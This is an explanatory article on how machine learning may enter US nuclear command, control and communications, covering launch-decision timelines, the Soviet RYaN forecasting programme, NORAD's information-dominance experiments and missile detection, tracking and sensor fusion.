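# Machine learning in nuclear command, control and communications: warning, decision support and the authority to launch

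## From a missile warning to a presidential decision

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, facilities and equipment that a national leader relies on to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and direct nuclear forces. In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. Computers have done part of the work since the 1950s. They pick out aircraft and missiles from radar clutter, predict where a warhead will land and carry messages to the forces. The US military now plans to add machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its commanders promise that humans will keep the decision to launch. The value of that promise depends partly on how a warning reaches the President and how many minutes remain when it arrives. The other nuclear-armed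 states have their own NC3 systems, but most of the public record is American.

### What NC3 does and who runs it

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), one of a series of official statements of US nuclear policy, lists five essential functions:

- detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means noticing an attack and working out how large it is, where it came from and what it will hit;
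- adaptive nuclear planning, or changing prepared strike plans to fit the crisis;
- decision-making conferencing, which puts the President and senior advisers on one secure call;
- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces.

A second list uses the Pentagon's wording from 2020: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. It appears in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The two lists largely overlap.

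The equipment behind these functions includes satellites that detect the heat of a rocket, radars that track missiles in flight, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and radio links that reach submerged submarines. Most of it serves conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. The Congressional Research Service (2024) relayed to Congress an estimate of 204 separate systems, and the same office's updated *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the number at 250. The increase of 46 in fifteen months is probably due more to a change in how systems are counted than to new ones being built.

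In 2018 the Secretary of Defense, Jim Mattis, made US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates the nuclear forces, the single operational commander for NC3. But the Space Force still runs the warning satellites and radars, the Navy and the Air Force own the airborne command posts, and NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, assesses attacks on North America. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that too many responsibilities remain split between organisations. New software is therefore likely to arrive piecemeal, through many programmes with different owners.

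The Congressional Budget Office expects NC3 to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. That figure covers "command, control, communications, and early-warning systems" (Breaking Defense, 2025), so it includes sensors as well as radios and command posts. About half of it, $79 billion, would go to modernisation. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated the cost of all US nuclear forces over the same decade at $946 billion.

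### Thirty minutes

Following one attack from launch to reply helps show where software could matter. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for an attack on the United States by Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and long-standing critic of plans for quick launch, wrote from outside government, so his timings are informed estimates, not an official schedule.

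About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of the first missile, whose engines burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite sends the detection straight to warning teams at NORAD, at STRATCOM and in the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room. The NORAD and STRATCOM teams then make the first human judgement in the chain. They have roughly three minutes, until minute four, to report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America.

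If the answer is medium or high, officers notify the President and spend the next five minutes connecting whichever advisers they can reach. Hays describes a series of such calls. The first conference assesses the warning data, a missile attack conference then coordinates the response, and a final one oversees the sending of orders. In Blair's account, the STRATCOM commander has about a minute, between minutes nine and ten, to describe the threat, explain the response options and their consequences, and recommend one. Other senior advisers speak only if the President asks them to. Some may miss the call, as has happened in exercises and real events.

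Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes ten and fifteen. The United States wants an attack confirmed by two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. On these timings, the President hears the options before the radars can provide the second confirmation, and then has until about minute seventeen to deliberate.

The next steps are fast because the military has scripted them. The President tells the war room which option to carry out, the war room checks the President's identity, and by minute twenty it has sent the forces an order half the length of a tweet. Missile crews authenticate the order and launch their missiles between minutes twenty-two and twenty-seven. The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes twenty-seven and thirty. US submarines begin firing some minutes later, and American warheads reach Russia about an hour after the sequence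 began.

Blair estimates that the President would have about seven minutes to decide. A Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority cites analysts who put it at less than ten, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear-risk non-profit, gives "at best 2-3 minutes". The estimates may differ mostly because they start counting at different points, since Blair assumes the President can deliberate while radars are still confirming the attack. Another Nuclear Threat Initiative analysis subtracts the time needed to launch from the incoming missiles' half-hour flight. Silo missiles need two minutes to launch and submarine missiles twelve, which leaves between eighteen and twenty-eight minutes for everything before the launch.

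All these figures are for missiles launched from Russian territory, which take around thirty minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines near the US coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Blair's schedule does not fit into fifteen minutes, because the first warheads would land before the President had finished deliberating. Blair adds that Russian cruise missiles fired from stealthy submarines would probably escape detection for their whole flight.

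The short decision time matters only if the President intends to launch before the warheads land. The Congressional Research Service notes that a President can wait, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines might survive an attack on US territory. Critics of prompt launch want to remove the option so that a President would always have time for better information. Its defenders reply that a President and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The government deliberately keeps its intentions vague. Sources also define "launch under attack" differently: the Nuclear Threat Initiative uses it for firing while the enemy missiles are still in the air, whereas Hays uses it for waiting until the first ones explode.

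The dispute matters for machine learning because it affects how much a faster assessment is worth. Saving a minute matters a great deal to a President determined to fire before impact, but little to one prepared to wait, for whom accuracy is nearly all that matters.

### Always and never

Cortino and Murphy summarize the country's requirements for NC3 as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever damage the network has suffered, and no nuclear weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. Military writers call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

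A missed attack breaks the "always" half. The missiles in their silos, the command posts and perhaps the President could be gone before anyone gave an order, and an enemy who thought this likely would have less to fear from striking first. If the President instead believes a false alarm and orders a launch, every code is valid and every crew acts correctly, so the "never" rule is formally intact even though the United States has started a nuclear war by mistake and nobody can call the missiles back. Strict control over who may launch therefore doesn't protect against a bad warning, and that protection depends entirely on the quality of the warning.

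Reducing one of the two errors also tends to increase the other. A launch detector has to separate rocket plumes from aurora, solar glare and interference. If its operators make it more sensitive, it detects fainter launches and detects launches sooner, but it also reports more glare as launches. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the instruction, the military can adjust the balance between providing warning and producing anomalous reports, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

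STRATCOM set that balance differently for different users. Commanders in a region within range of short-range missiles wanted reports as quickly as possible and accepted more false ones, since their troops mainly needed time to protect themselves. For warning of an attack on the United States, the instruction required reports to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since, but the trade-off remains because it comes from the physics. Machine learning appeals to engineers because a classifier that told plumes from glare more reliably could reduce both missed launches and false reports, rather than trading one for the other.

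### Two kinds of warning

The 2011 instruction defines strategic warning, in its older sense, as a notification "that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent". It might arrive minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand and would probably come from intelligence. An example would be reports that Russia had dispersed its mobile missiles two days before an attack. Tactical warning is notice from sensors that missiles have already been launched, and Blair's whole timeline falls into this category.

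Recent writing often merges strategic and tactical warning. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, another primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), puts radars and infrared satellites under "strategic warning" and uses the phrase for detecting missiles in flight. Hayes finds a similar ambiguity in STRATCOM's own definition, because "imminent" can describe an attack that is minutes or days away.

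Software that uses troop movements and intercepted messages to estimate whether a government is preparing to attack is forecasting human intentions, and it may have days to do so. Software that determines whether a bright spot is a rocket has to identify a physical object within a few minutes. The two kinds of software need different data and fail in different ways, so a claim such as "AI will improve strategic warning" means little unless it specifies which kind it refers to.

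### Old automation and learned software

NC3 has used automation from the start. Hays traces its use from SAGE, an air-defence network of the 1950s whose large computers turned radar returns into aircraft tracks. Processors in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System later filtered cluttered radar returns, and the Defense Support Program satellites of the 1970s automatically recognised the infrared signature of a missile plume. Automatic tools also track force readiness and, once a human has made the decision, draft launch messages.

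Nearly all of this works by rules. An engineer might specify that a heat source above a certain brightness, moving along a ballistic path, triggers an alert. Another engineer can later read the rule, test its limits and explain why it triggered a given alert. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile early warning relies on rule-based software and that human operators validate its results. They add that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

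A machine-learning model learns its rule from examples instead of having engineers write it. Engineers collect labeled examples, such as thousands of recordings of missile plumes and thousands of glare, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. The model may pick up patterns too subtle for anyone to specify. Engineers can measure how often it is right on further examples, but they cannot read its rule directly from those numbers, and they have no guarantee of how it will perform on inputs unlike the training data.

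Mishra and Reiner also distinguish deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, from all others. This distinction works less well, because a trained model whose parameters are fixed can be deterministic and still be impossible to explain. They also use the term "AI" loosely when they repeat the common remark that it has been part of nuclear operations for decades. The remark is true if AI includes hand-written rules, but that record comes mostly from this older kind of software, which limits how much reassurance it offers about trained models.

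### Where machine learning is likely to enter first

Saltini and colleagues expect the main uses to be in warning and in decision support, meaning software that summarises a situation, calculates consequences or proposes options for a human who decides. They rank updating target lists second. There are good reasons to agree with this order. Warning produces far more data than a watch team can look through in three minutes, and much of the work is pattern recognition, which machine learning does well. Decision support has to condense the result into one short briefing that a President can absorb. In both cases the output goes to a person, so officials can adopt the software and still say that a human decides. They also have an opportunity to add it, because the Pentagon is replacing many of the components anyway as part of its modernisation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*,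 describes today's early warning as semi-automated and sees room for AI to improve how it processes, verifies and presents information.

Hays offers the more hopeful reason that clearer warning data could leave time for a longer conference with more people on the line. Blair's timeline suggests a limit to how much time could be gained. Software cannot lengthen the missile's flight or enable a radar to detect it before it comes into view. It can save time only in the first ten minutes, and people spend about half of those reaching one another by telephone. Hays also notes that some experts fear automated aids at this stage would make a miscalculation more likely.

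Much of NC3 is secret, so it is hard to establish how far any of this has gone. Public claims about machine learning in NC3 fall into three grades.

A use is *confirmed* when the organisation that runs the software has said publicly that it is in service. For example, NORAD has said that a tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture, and Mishra and Reiner list it among uses of machine learning. This confirms only that NORAD uses such software on sensor data, not that learned software decides whether a missile launch goes into a report to the President.

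A use is *planned* when officials have announced an intention, requested money or set a requirement. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decision-making, and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The second phrase implies that Cotton thought a gap still existed. The 2022 review had promised "advanced decision support technology" and better attack assessment, but the passage does not mention machine learning, so on its own it counts only as a plan for new decision aids.

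A use is *inferred* when an outside writer reasons from indirect signs. Saltini and colleagues say openly that they have "connected the dots". They expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI, although they acknowledge that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention it. They may well prove right about this. Their inference about "adaptive nuclear planning" has less support, because it rests only on the word "adaptive", which they take as a sign of AI tools that would generate and re-rank strike options continuously. Hays describes the same planning as something STRATCOM already does to give a President options tailored to the crisis, and does not mention AI.

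## Predicting an attack from intelligence before any launch

Blair's timeline starts with a missile already in the air. Strategic warning, in the older sense of notice that an attack may be coming, could arrive days earlier, and a few days would be worth far more to a President than the minute or two that faster launch detection might save. Intelligence agencies have long looked for signs of a coming attack, and software now lets them check far more evidence than analysts have time to read.

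### From a normal day to an alert

In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, who then led both NORAD and U.S. Northern Command, explained the method to reporters using a car park as an example. According to the transcript in Military Online's *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), software counts the cars at a site of interest over time and learns the average. When the count changes by more than a set amount, it sends an alert, and someone points a better sensor, such as an imaging satellite, at the site.

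A full system would do this for many sites and many kinds of data. Image-recognition models can count aircraft on a ramp, missile trucks outside a garage or submarines at a pier. Other inputs might include the volume of a base's radio traffic, ship positions and news reports. For each, the software estimates what is usual for that place and season, and how much it normally varies. Suppose a garrison usually has 40 missile trucks in view, with a standard deviation of three. A count of 28 is four standard deviations below normal and would trigger an alert at almost any threshold. More complex models look for combinations, such as a half-empty garrison that has also gone quiet on the radio.

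The image model learns to recognise trucks and aircraft from labelled pictures, which are plentiful. The baseline of normal activity is learned from the site's own history, which needs no labels. Neither method learns what preparations for a nuclear attack look like, so an alert means only that something is unusual, and an analyst still has to find out why.

The Pentagon has years of experience with the image-recognition part of this task. Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Project Maven began in 2017 because analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. He said Maven's engineers built models to flag objects of interest for analysts to look at.

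### RYaN, the Soviet attempt

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to forecast a nuclear attack from indicators, in a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Much of the detail comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released a partly censored version in 2015.

Soviet leaders had good reason to want earlier notice. The Advisory Board estimated that before the early 1980s Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. Almost all Soviet missiles in silos could launch within several minutes, but the bombers would probably have needed many hours or days to get ready, and the submarines in port several days. New radars and satellites raised the warning time to about 30 minutes by 1983. NATO then began to deploy Pershing II missiles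 in West Germany, and by Soviet calculations the warning time for Moscow fell to about eight minutes. The Soviets assumed the Pershing had a range of 2,500 km, but its actual range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been running a computer model since 1979 to detect when such an attack was becoming likely. The model held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the state planning agency contributed secret figures on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves. The model scored the Soviet Union's combined power against that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. Soviet experts considered the country safe at 60, would have liked 70, and treated 40 as the critical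 threshold. By 1984 the score was 45, and the Politburo, the top Soviet leaders, was reportedly receiving results every month.

It isn't clear what would have happened if the score had fallen to 40. The KGB and the military leadership would have told the politicians that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to one passage of the review, the Soviet Union would also have launched a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors have blacked out nearby words that might show where the claim came from. The Advisory Board found no sign that the model was connected to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it.

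The model measured relative strength, not preparations for an attack. It inferred danger from relative strength on the single assumption that the United States would be tempted to strike once it was far enough ahead. A stagnating Soviet economy would therefore have pushed the score towards "attack likely" even if Washington had done nothing. The Advisory Board suspected that the leaders trusted the score partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Nothing in the review suggests that the model learned its weights from data, so it is a precedent for scoring danger from indicators more than for machine learning.

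The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to watch for direct signs of an attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then its head, gave a special institute until November to draw up the first list of what to collect, although its staff asked for more time. Officers soon reported on the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings, on blood donation, and on slaughterhouses and post offices. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces East German files that include a later KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. Several concern offices in Washington, and the places to watch included the White House car park.

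The reporting rules did the most damage. From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers working on the programme in London believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent in whatever fitted the list. One report described a local campaign for blood donors, and KGB headquarters praised it as especially interesting. Another, about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base, was taken from a British newspaper and sent to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so headquarters could not easily tell that an alarming cable was a rewritten news story. The Advisory Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further.

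Better analysis in Moscow would not have solved this, because the data were already distorted when they arrived. A modern anomaly detector given the same cables would have correctly found that alarming reports from London were increasing, but they were increasing because Moscow demanded them.

The indicator list had other weaknesses. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no evidence that the KGB or its East German partner ranked or weighted the 292 indicators, or set a number that would mean war. The weights and thresholds belonged to the separate computer model. The East Germans reported in 1986 that they could cover 226 of the indicators, but did not say whether these pointed towards war. Fischer also considers the scheme already outdated, because a third of US strategic forces were always on alert and the rest could be readied quickly, which left little mobilisation to observe. Jones,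 a historian at the National Security Archive, is more generous and thinks the full catalogue looks more rational than the extracts a defector had published. For example, RYaN's watchers had identified the aircraft from which a President would command a nuclear war. The monthly reports continued until April 1989, well after relations had improved.

### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

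NORAD and U.S. Northern Command began their own attempt in December 2020 with the first Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE), a digital table-top exercise. According to U.S. Northern Command (2021), it produced a prototype of AI-enabled early-warning alerts about the movements of major rivals, and STRATCOM was one of the commands that took part. The second experiment, in March 2021, involved all eleven US combatant commands and tested three decision aids (Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia) in a worldwide scenario with two near-peer opponents.

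The third experiment, which prompted VanHerck's briefing, ran from 8 to 15 July 2021. The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) describes a scenario mostly about logistics, in which an opponent threatened supply routes such as the Panama Canal. The software drew on satellites, radars, undersea sensors, cyber and other intelligence, and commercially available information. VanHerck stressed that this data already existed. The gain came from looking at it sooner, because analysts had sometimes studied intelligence for days before sharing it, and might not have looked at some satellite images at all.

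VanHerck told reporters that the commands had been using this kind of monitoring for over a year, and described the extra notice it gave: "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days." This is the main public claim for machine learning in strategic warning, but very little public evidence supports it. VanHerck gave no example of an event that the software had flagged days ahead, and did not say how many alerts were false, how many real movements the software missed, or how much sooner it detected movements than analysts working without it. Much of the experiment is classified, so the military may have figures that it has not published.

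The series then moved away from warning. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that NORAD and Northern Command led the first four experiments and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office relaunched the series, with several more planned for 2023. A speaker in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* said the later rounds were meant to get the armed services to share data and make joint decisions. By spring 2025 the office had finished the thirteenth round and left some of its data-sharing equipment in the Pacific for operational use, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Republic World (2025) reported that the Pentagon also planned smaller events called GIDE X because problems integrating data had prevented full use of the results.

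The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is the system to watch in 2026. Stanley told Congress in May that it had more than 50,000 users, that it gave everyone from deployed troops to the President a shared picture, and that it was becoming a permanent, department-wide programme. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that another Pentagon project, Agent Network, aims to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven.

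VanHerck had named Project Maven as a supporter of the third experiment, but its use to warn of nuclear attack remains an inference. Stanley's statement covers targeting, logistics and the war with Iran, and does not mention GIDE or strategic warning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while the department concentrates on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But strategic warning comes from intelligence analysis, so learned software could influence what a President hears about a rival's intentions even if no one installs it in an NC3 system.

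### Why forecasting is harder than detection

Engineers building a launch detector can record hundreds of real launches, because countries test missiles and send up satellites, but nobody has a recording of a nuclear-armed state preparing a surprise nuclear attack on another. A forecasting model therefore has to learn from substitutes such as conventional wars, exercises and past crises, and its builders have to assume that preparations for a real attack would look similar. The KGB made the same kind of assumption when it drew on the Second World War.

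Because preparations for an attack are so rare, most alarms will be false even if the software is very good. Suppose a rival seriously prepares an attack once in fifty years, and the software always notices but also raises a false alarm in one week out of a hundred. Fifty years contain 2,600 weeks, so there will be about 26 false alarms and one real one, and any given alarm has about a 4% chance of being real. If the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, the chance would still be only about 28%. These numbers are invented, but the real ones would be difficult to obtain, because nobody can measure how often software notices an event that has never happened.

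Exercises are a particular problem because armies rehearse what they would do in war. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its annual practice of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it tested new procedures, and staff moved forces on paper from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had kept them at general alert throughout. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The exercise followed a radio-silent airlift of US soldiers to Europe, which the National Security Archive puts at 19,000 soldiers and Jones at 16,000.

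The Soviet Union reacted as it previously had only in real crises. It put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, moved nuclear weapons to their units by helicopter, and suspended almost all flights except intelligence missions for a week. The Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, although it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge and noted that US intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Fischer doubts that the leadership expected war, and quotes Andropov telling an East German minister in 1981 that the Americans wanted superiority but were not willing to start a war.

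A learned baseline does not solve the problem of exercises. If its builders count exercises as normal activity, an attack that starts under cover of an exercise will also look normal. If they leave exercises out, the software will raise an alarm every autumn, when the exercises are held. Soviet planners took seriously the danger that an exercise could hide an attack, and their war games had NATO attacking out of a large training manoeuvre.

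Opponents can also deceive. If they know someone is counting the cars, they can leave them in place or move them every week until movement becomes part of the baseline. In 1984 a KGB deputy director told the East Germans that the service had to solve "the problem of not getting deceived" by its indicators. The KGB probably underestimated the danger. The FBI later told the Advisory Board that American agencies had given some double agents material that could suggest the United States was able and willing to strike first. Soviet commanders ordered many of their alert measures in secret, and the Advisory Board doubted that US intelligence would see as many signs of a real attack as it expected to.

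American analysts made the opposite mistake to the KGB's. In two formal estimates in 1984, they wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war, and they treated statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Advisory Board thought the evidence did not justify that much confidence. It wanted analysts to present a few possible explanations, each with a rough probability and a judgement of how bad it would be to reject it wrongly. The same advice suits software, because a single danger score, like the KGB's 45, does not show which unlikely explanations could lead to nuclear war if ignored.

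### Finding forces that are meant to stay hidden

Tools that detect preparations for an attack can also find targets. Several countries put nuclear missiles on trucks so that an enemy does not know exactly where they are and cannot destroy them all in a first strike. This gives those countries a second-strike force, one that can still retaliate after an attack.

How well this works depends on how often someone sees the truck and how quickly they recognise it. An hour after its last sighting, a truck that drives at 50 km/h could be anywhere within about 7,900 square kilometres. After five minutes the area is only about 55 square kilometres, and there are fewer places to search if the truck has to stay on roads. More satellites shorten the gap between pictures, and machine learning reduces the time it takes to find the truck in each one. VanHerck was talking about warning when he claimed that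 software had cut such delays from days or hours to minutes, but the claim is also relevant here.

An attacker would still face serious difficulties. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and by then the truck could be 25 km away. The attacker would also have to find nearly every launcher. If the software had a 95% chance of locating each of 50 launchers, independently of the others, the chance of locating all 50 would be about 8%, and on average two or three would survive to retaliate. Decoys, tunnels and cloud would make the search harder, although imaging radar works through cloud.

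But the owner of the launchers doesn't know the attacker's success rate and has reason to assume it is high. Software used to monitor a garrison for signs of an attack also looks the same from the outside as software used to collect targets. Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran, so a government that finds Maven being used to monitor its missile bases could reasonably suspect both warning and targeting.

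Soviet behaviour in the 1980s suggests how an exposed country might respond. The Soviet Union kept only about 15 to 18% of its missile submarines at sea, and it had learned from an American spy ring how successfully the US Navy tracked them. Before 1980, submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order, but by the mid-1980s they could do so in 20 minutes. The Advisory Board connects the shorter launch time to a general fear of surprise attack, and tracking was probably only one cause. Shorter launch times make a force harder to destroy but leave less time to discover that a warning was false.

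### What leaders would do with the extra days

A reporter at the 2021 briefing asked whether such software might become a self-fulfilling prophecy, with its users reading hostile intentions into ambiguous data. VanHerck replied that the effect would be "exactly the opposite". In his view, commanders now learn of a rival's move late and may have only escalatory options left. With days of notice, leaders could pick up the phone, make a public statement or position forces to deter the move, and humans would make all of these decisions.

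This argument is strong for telephone calls. A call based on a false alarm does little harm, so leaders could act on warnings that are right only 4% of the time. An alert that merely sends a satellite to take another look does even less harm. Moving forces is riskier because the other side is watching for such movements. The Advisory Board warned that the United States could have raised the risk of war in 1983 by redeploying forces in ways that set off the Soviet warning system. If both sides use anomaly detectors, one side's precaution becomes an anomaly for the other, and faster software gives people less time to interrupt the cycle of reactions.

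Pre-emption is the more serious objection. Soviet military writers held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, and Soviet forces regularly practised striking just before a large NATO nuclear attack. The KGB said in cables that early warning was needed for "retaliatory measures", but Fischer argues that the logic of the programme points to striking first. A government that thinks this way gains little from a warning unless it acts before the enemy launches, and it would then be acting on a forecast, with no missile yet for radar to detect.

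In 1983, Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, learned of the Soviet alert during the Able Archer exercise and chose not to respond in kind. The Advisory Board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because the officers involved had received no guidance on what the Soviet activity might mean. Software like VanHerck's would probably have shown Perroots more of that activity, and sooner. But he could not have learned from the software whether the Soviet forces were preparing to attack or feared an attack, and the right response depended on which it was.

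## Detecting a launch and combining the sensors

Software is much better suited to measuring a missile in flight than to guessing at intentions, as Perroots had to do with the Soviets. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, which Hayes analyses, divides the warning work into three roles. Detection means picking a launch out of background noise. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. Hand-written software already does much of this, so the case for a trained model depends on what it would improve at each step and what it might make worse.

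### From heat to a launch report

The current infrared satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which the United States began deploying in 2011 to replace satellites designed in the 1970s. Some stay above a fixed point on the equator, and others follow long elliptical orbits. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says the system is meant to report faster, be more accurate and detect fainter threats. Its successor, Next-Gen OPIR, will add several satellites in polar orbits, according to the Congressional Research Service.

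An infrared camera records the scene below as a grid of pixels. A conventional detector subtracts the usual background from each pixel and flags any that exceed a threshold. Suppose a camera has a million pixels and takes a picture every second, and the threshold is five standard deviations above the background. If the noise were purely random, about one picture in three or four would contain a false detection. Requiring the bright spot to reappear in the same or a neighbouring pixel in the next picture would reduce that to about one every two weeks.

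Real clutter is harder to remove because it isn't random. Sunlight reflected from a high cloud can last for minutes, so a hundred pictures of it are hardly better evidence than one. Engineers therefore add rules about how a rocket's plume should move and brighten. A learned detector would instead analyze a whole sequence of pictures at once. It could also estimate the type of missile from how the brightness changes as each stage burns out. The 2011 instruction treats "mistyping", such as confusing a regional missile with one that belongs in the strategic reports, as a separate error because the type determines what commanders do next.

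Hayes reports that the crew at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the satellites, typically sees six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift, and that recent wars have produced hundreds in a day. These figures give a rough idea of how much training data exists. But few of the launches are of intercontinental missiles, and none has been part of a mass attack on the United States, so engineers would have to assume that a model trained on one or two missiles at a time still works when two hundred plumes appear together.

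Whether a signal is clutter also depends on what the analyst is looking for. Infrared satellites detect jet afterburners as well as rockets, and the early ones picked up so many Soviet Backfire bombers that the United States set up a special project to use the data. A model trained to keep only missile detections would discard the data on bombers.

### Following the missile by radar

The main early-warning radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. Most also track satellites, and the three upgraded ones, in California, Greenland and the United Kingdom, guide missile defences as well. Early in processing, a radar's software therefore compares each new object with a catalogue of known satellites and sets aside the matches.

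A radar measures a missile's position again and again, always with some error, and tracking software has to turn the measurements into a path. The standard method is the Kalman filter. It uses the laws of motion to predict where the missile should be at the next measurement, then moves that prediction part of the way towards what the radar measured:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

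P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 200 km with a standard deviation of 3 km, and the radar measures 206 km with a standard deviation of 1 km. Then K is 0.9 and the new estimate is 205.4 km, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 km, slightly smaller than the radar's.

The software also uses these numbers to help decide whether the measurement belongs to this missile. The gap of 6 km is about twice the combined standard deviation of 3.2 km, which is small enough that the software would normally add the measurement to the track. A gap of 20 km would be more than six times the standard deviation, so the software would start a new track.

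When many objects fly close together, matching by position alone becomes unreliable. A neural network could also compare the strength and shape of the echoes. It would be less useful for predicting motion, because Newton's laws predict a ballistic missile's path extremely well after its engines stop, and a learned model would need a great deal of data just to match their accuracy. Learning may help more with hypersonic gliders, which can turn in ways that equations can't predict.

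The next step is classification, which means telling a warhead from a spent rocket stage, debris or a decoy. How well a radar can do this depends partly on its frequency, because a classifier cannot recover detail that the radar did not record. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* explains that higher frequencies give more detailed images, and contrasts the newer radars that use them with the early-warning network built in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

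Real recordings of enemy warheads and decoys are also scarce. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fusion-Based Target Recognition Systems* describes machine-learning software that recognises targets by combining data from several kinds of sensor. The software trains on synthetic data and measurements of small-scale models because real sensors cannot supply enough data. The laboratory says that combining sensors identifies more real targets and reduces false alarms from decoys, but it gives no figures, and its work covers Air Force targets in general. Telling decoys from warheads matters more for an interceptor, which may have only one chance to hit the right object, than for a warning team. Mistaking decoys for warheads mainly leads the team to overstate the size of the attack to the President.

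### One assessment from many reports

The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, or ITW/AA, combines data from the satellites and radars so that commanders can judge whether an attack is under way. It also receives reports from satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which provide a third kind of evidence, but only after a weapon has gone off. A directive from the U.S. Space Force (2022) makes missile warning and detonation detection the job of its space warning units within ITW/AA, except for Cobra Dane, one of its missile-warning radars.

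The software first has to work out which reports describe the same missile. A conventional program extends the satellite's track forward to where the missile should enter the radar's view, then checks whether the radar detected something there at the expected time and heading. It can mistakenly count one missile twice or combine two missiles into one track. The 2011 instruction uses the term "double release" for one version of the first error, in which a station reports a single missile under two track numbers.

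The communication links can also make one piece of evidence look like two, because sensors send each report over a fast link and again over a slower one that could survive an attack. When the fast copy has arrived, software at the correlation centre has to identify the slow copy as a duplicate and delete it.

A trained model could learn this matching from past launches that both satellites and radars recorded, but there is no public confirmation that ITW/AA contains one. Saltini and colleagues describe automated algorithms in the system but do not call them learned. They separately say that "we can assume" warning systems will use AI to combine sensors. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Mishra says that sensors and early-warning components feeding NC3 already use AI, but names no system. Two months later Mishra and Reiner described missile early warning as rule-based,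 so Mishra may have been using "AI" in its broad sense. Hayes's statement that AI applications "no doubt" supplement the modernised system is a reasonable guess.

People carry out the last step, assessment. A NORAD team correlates the event and makes a recommendation to NORAD's commander. STRATCOM's commander makes the assessment if the responsible command can't. A model could in principle turn all the sensor data into a probability of attack. But like forecasting models, it would lack real examples to learn from, and it wouldn't have most of the information a commander considers, such as whether the two countries are already at war.

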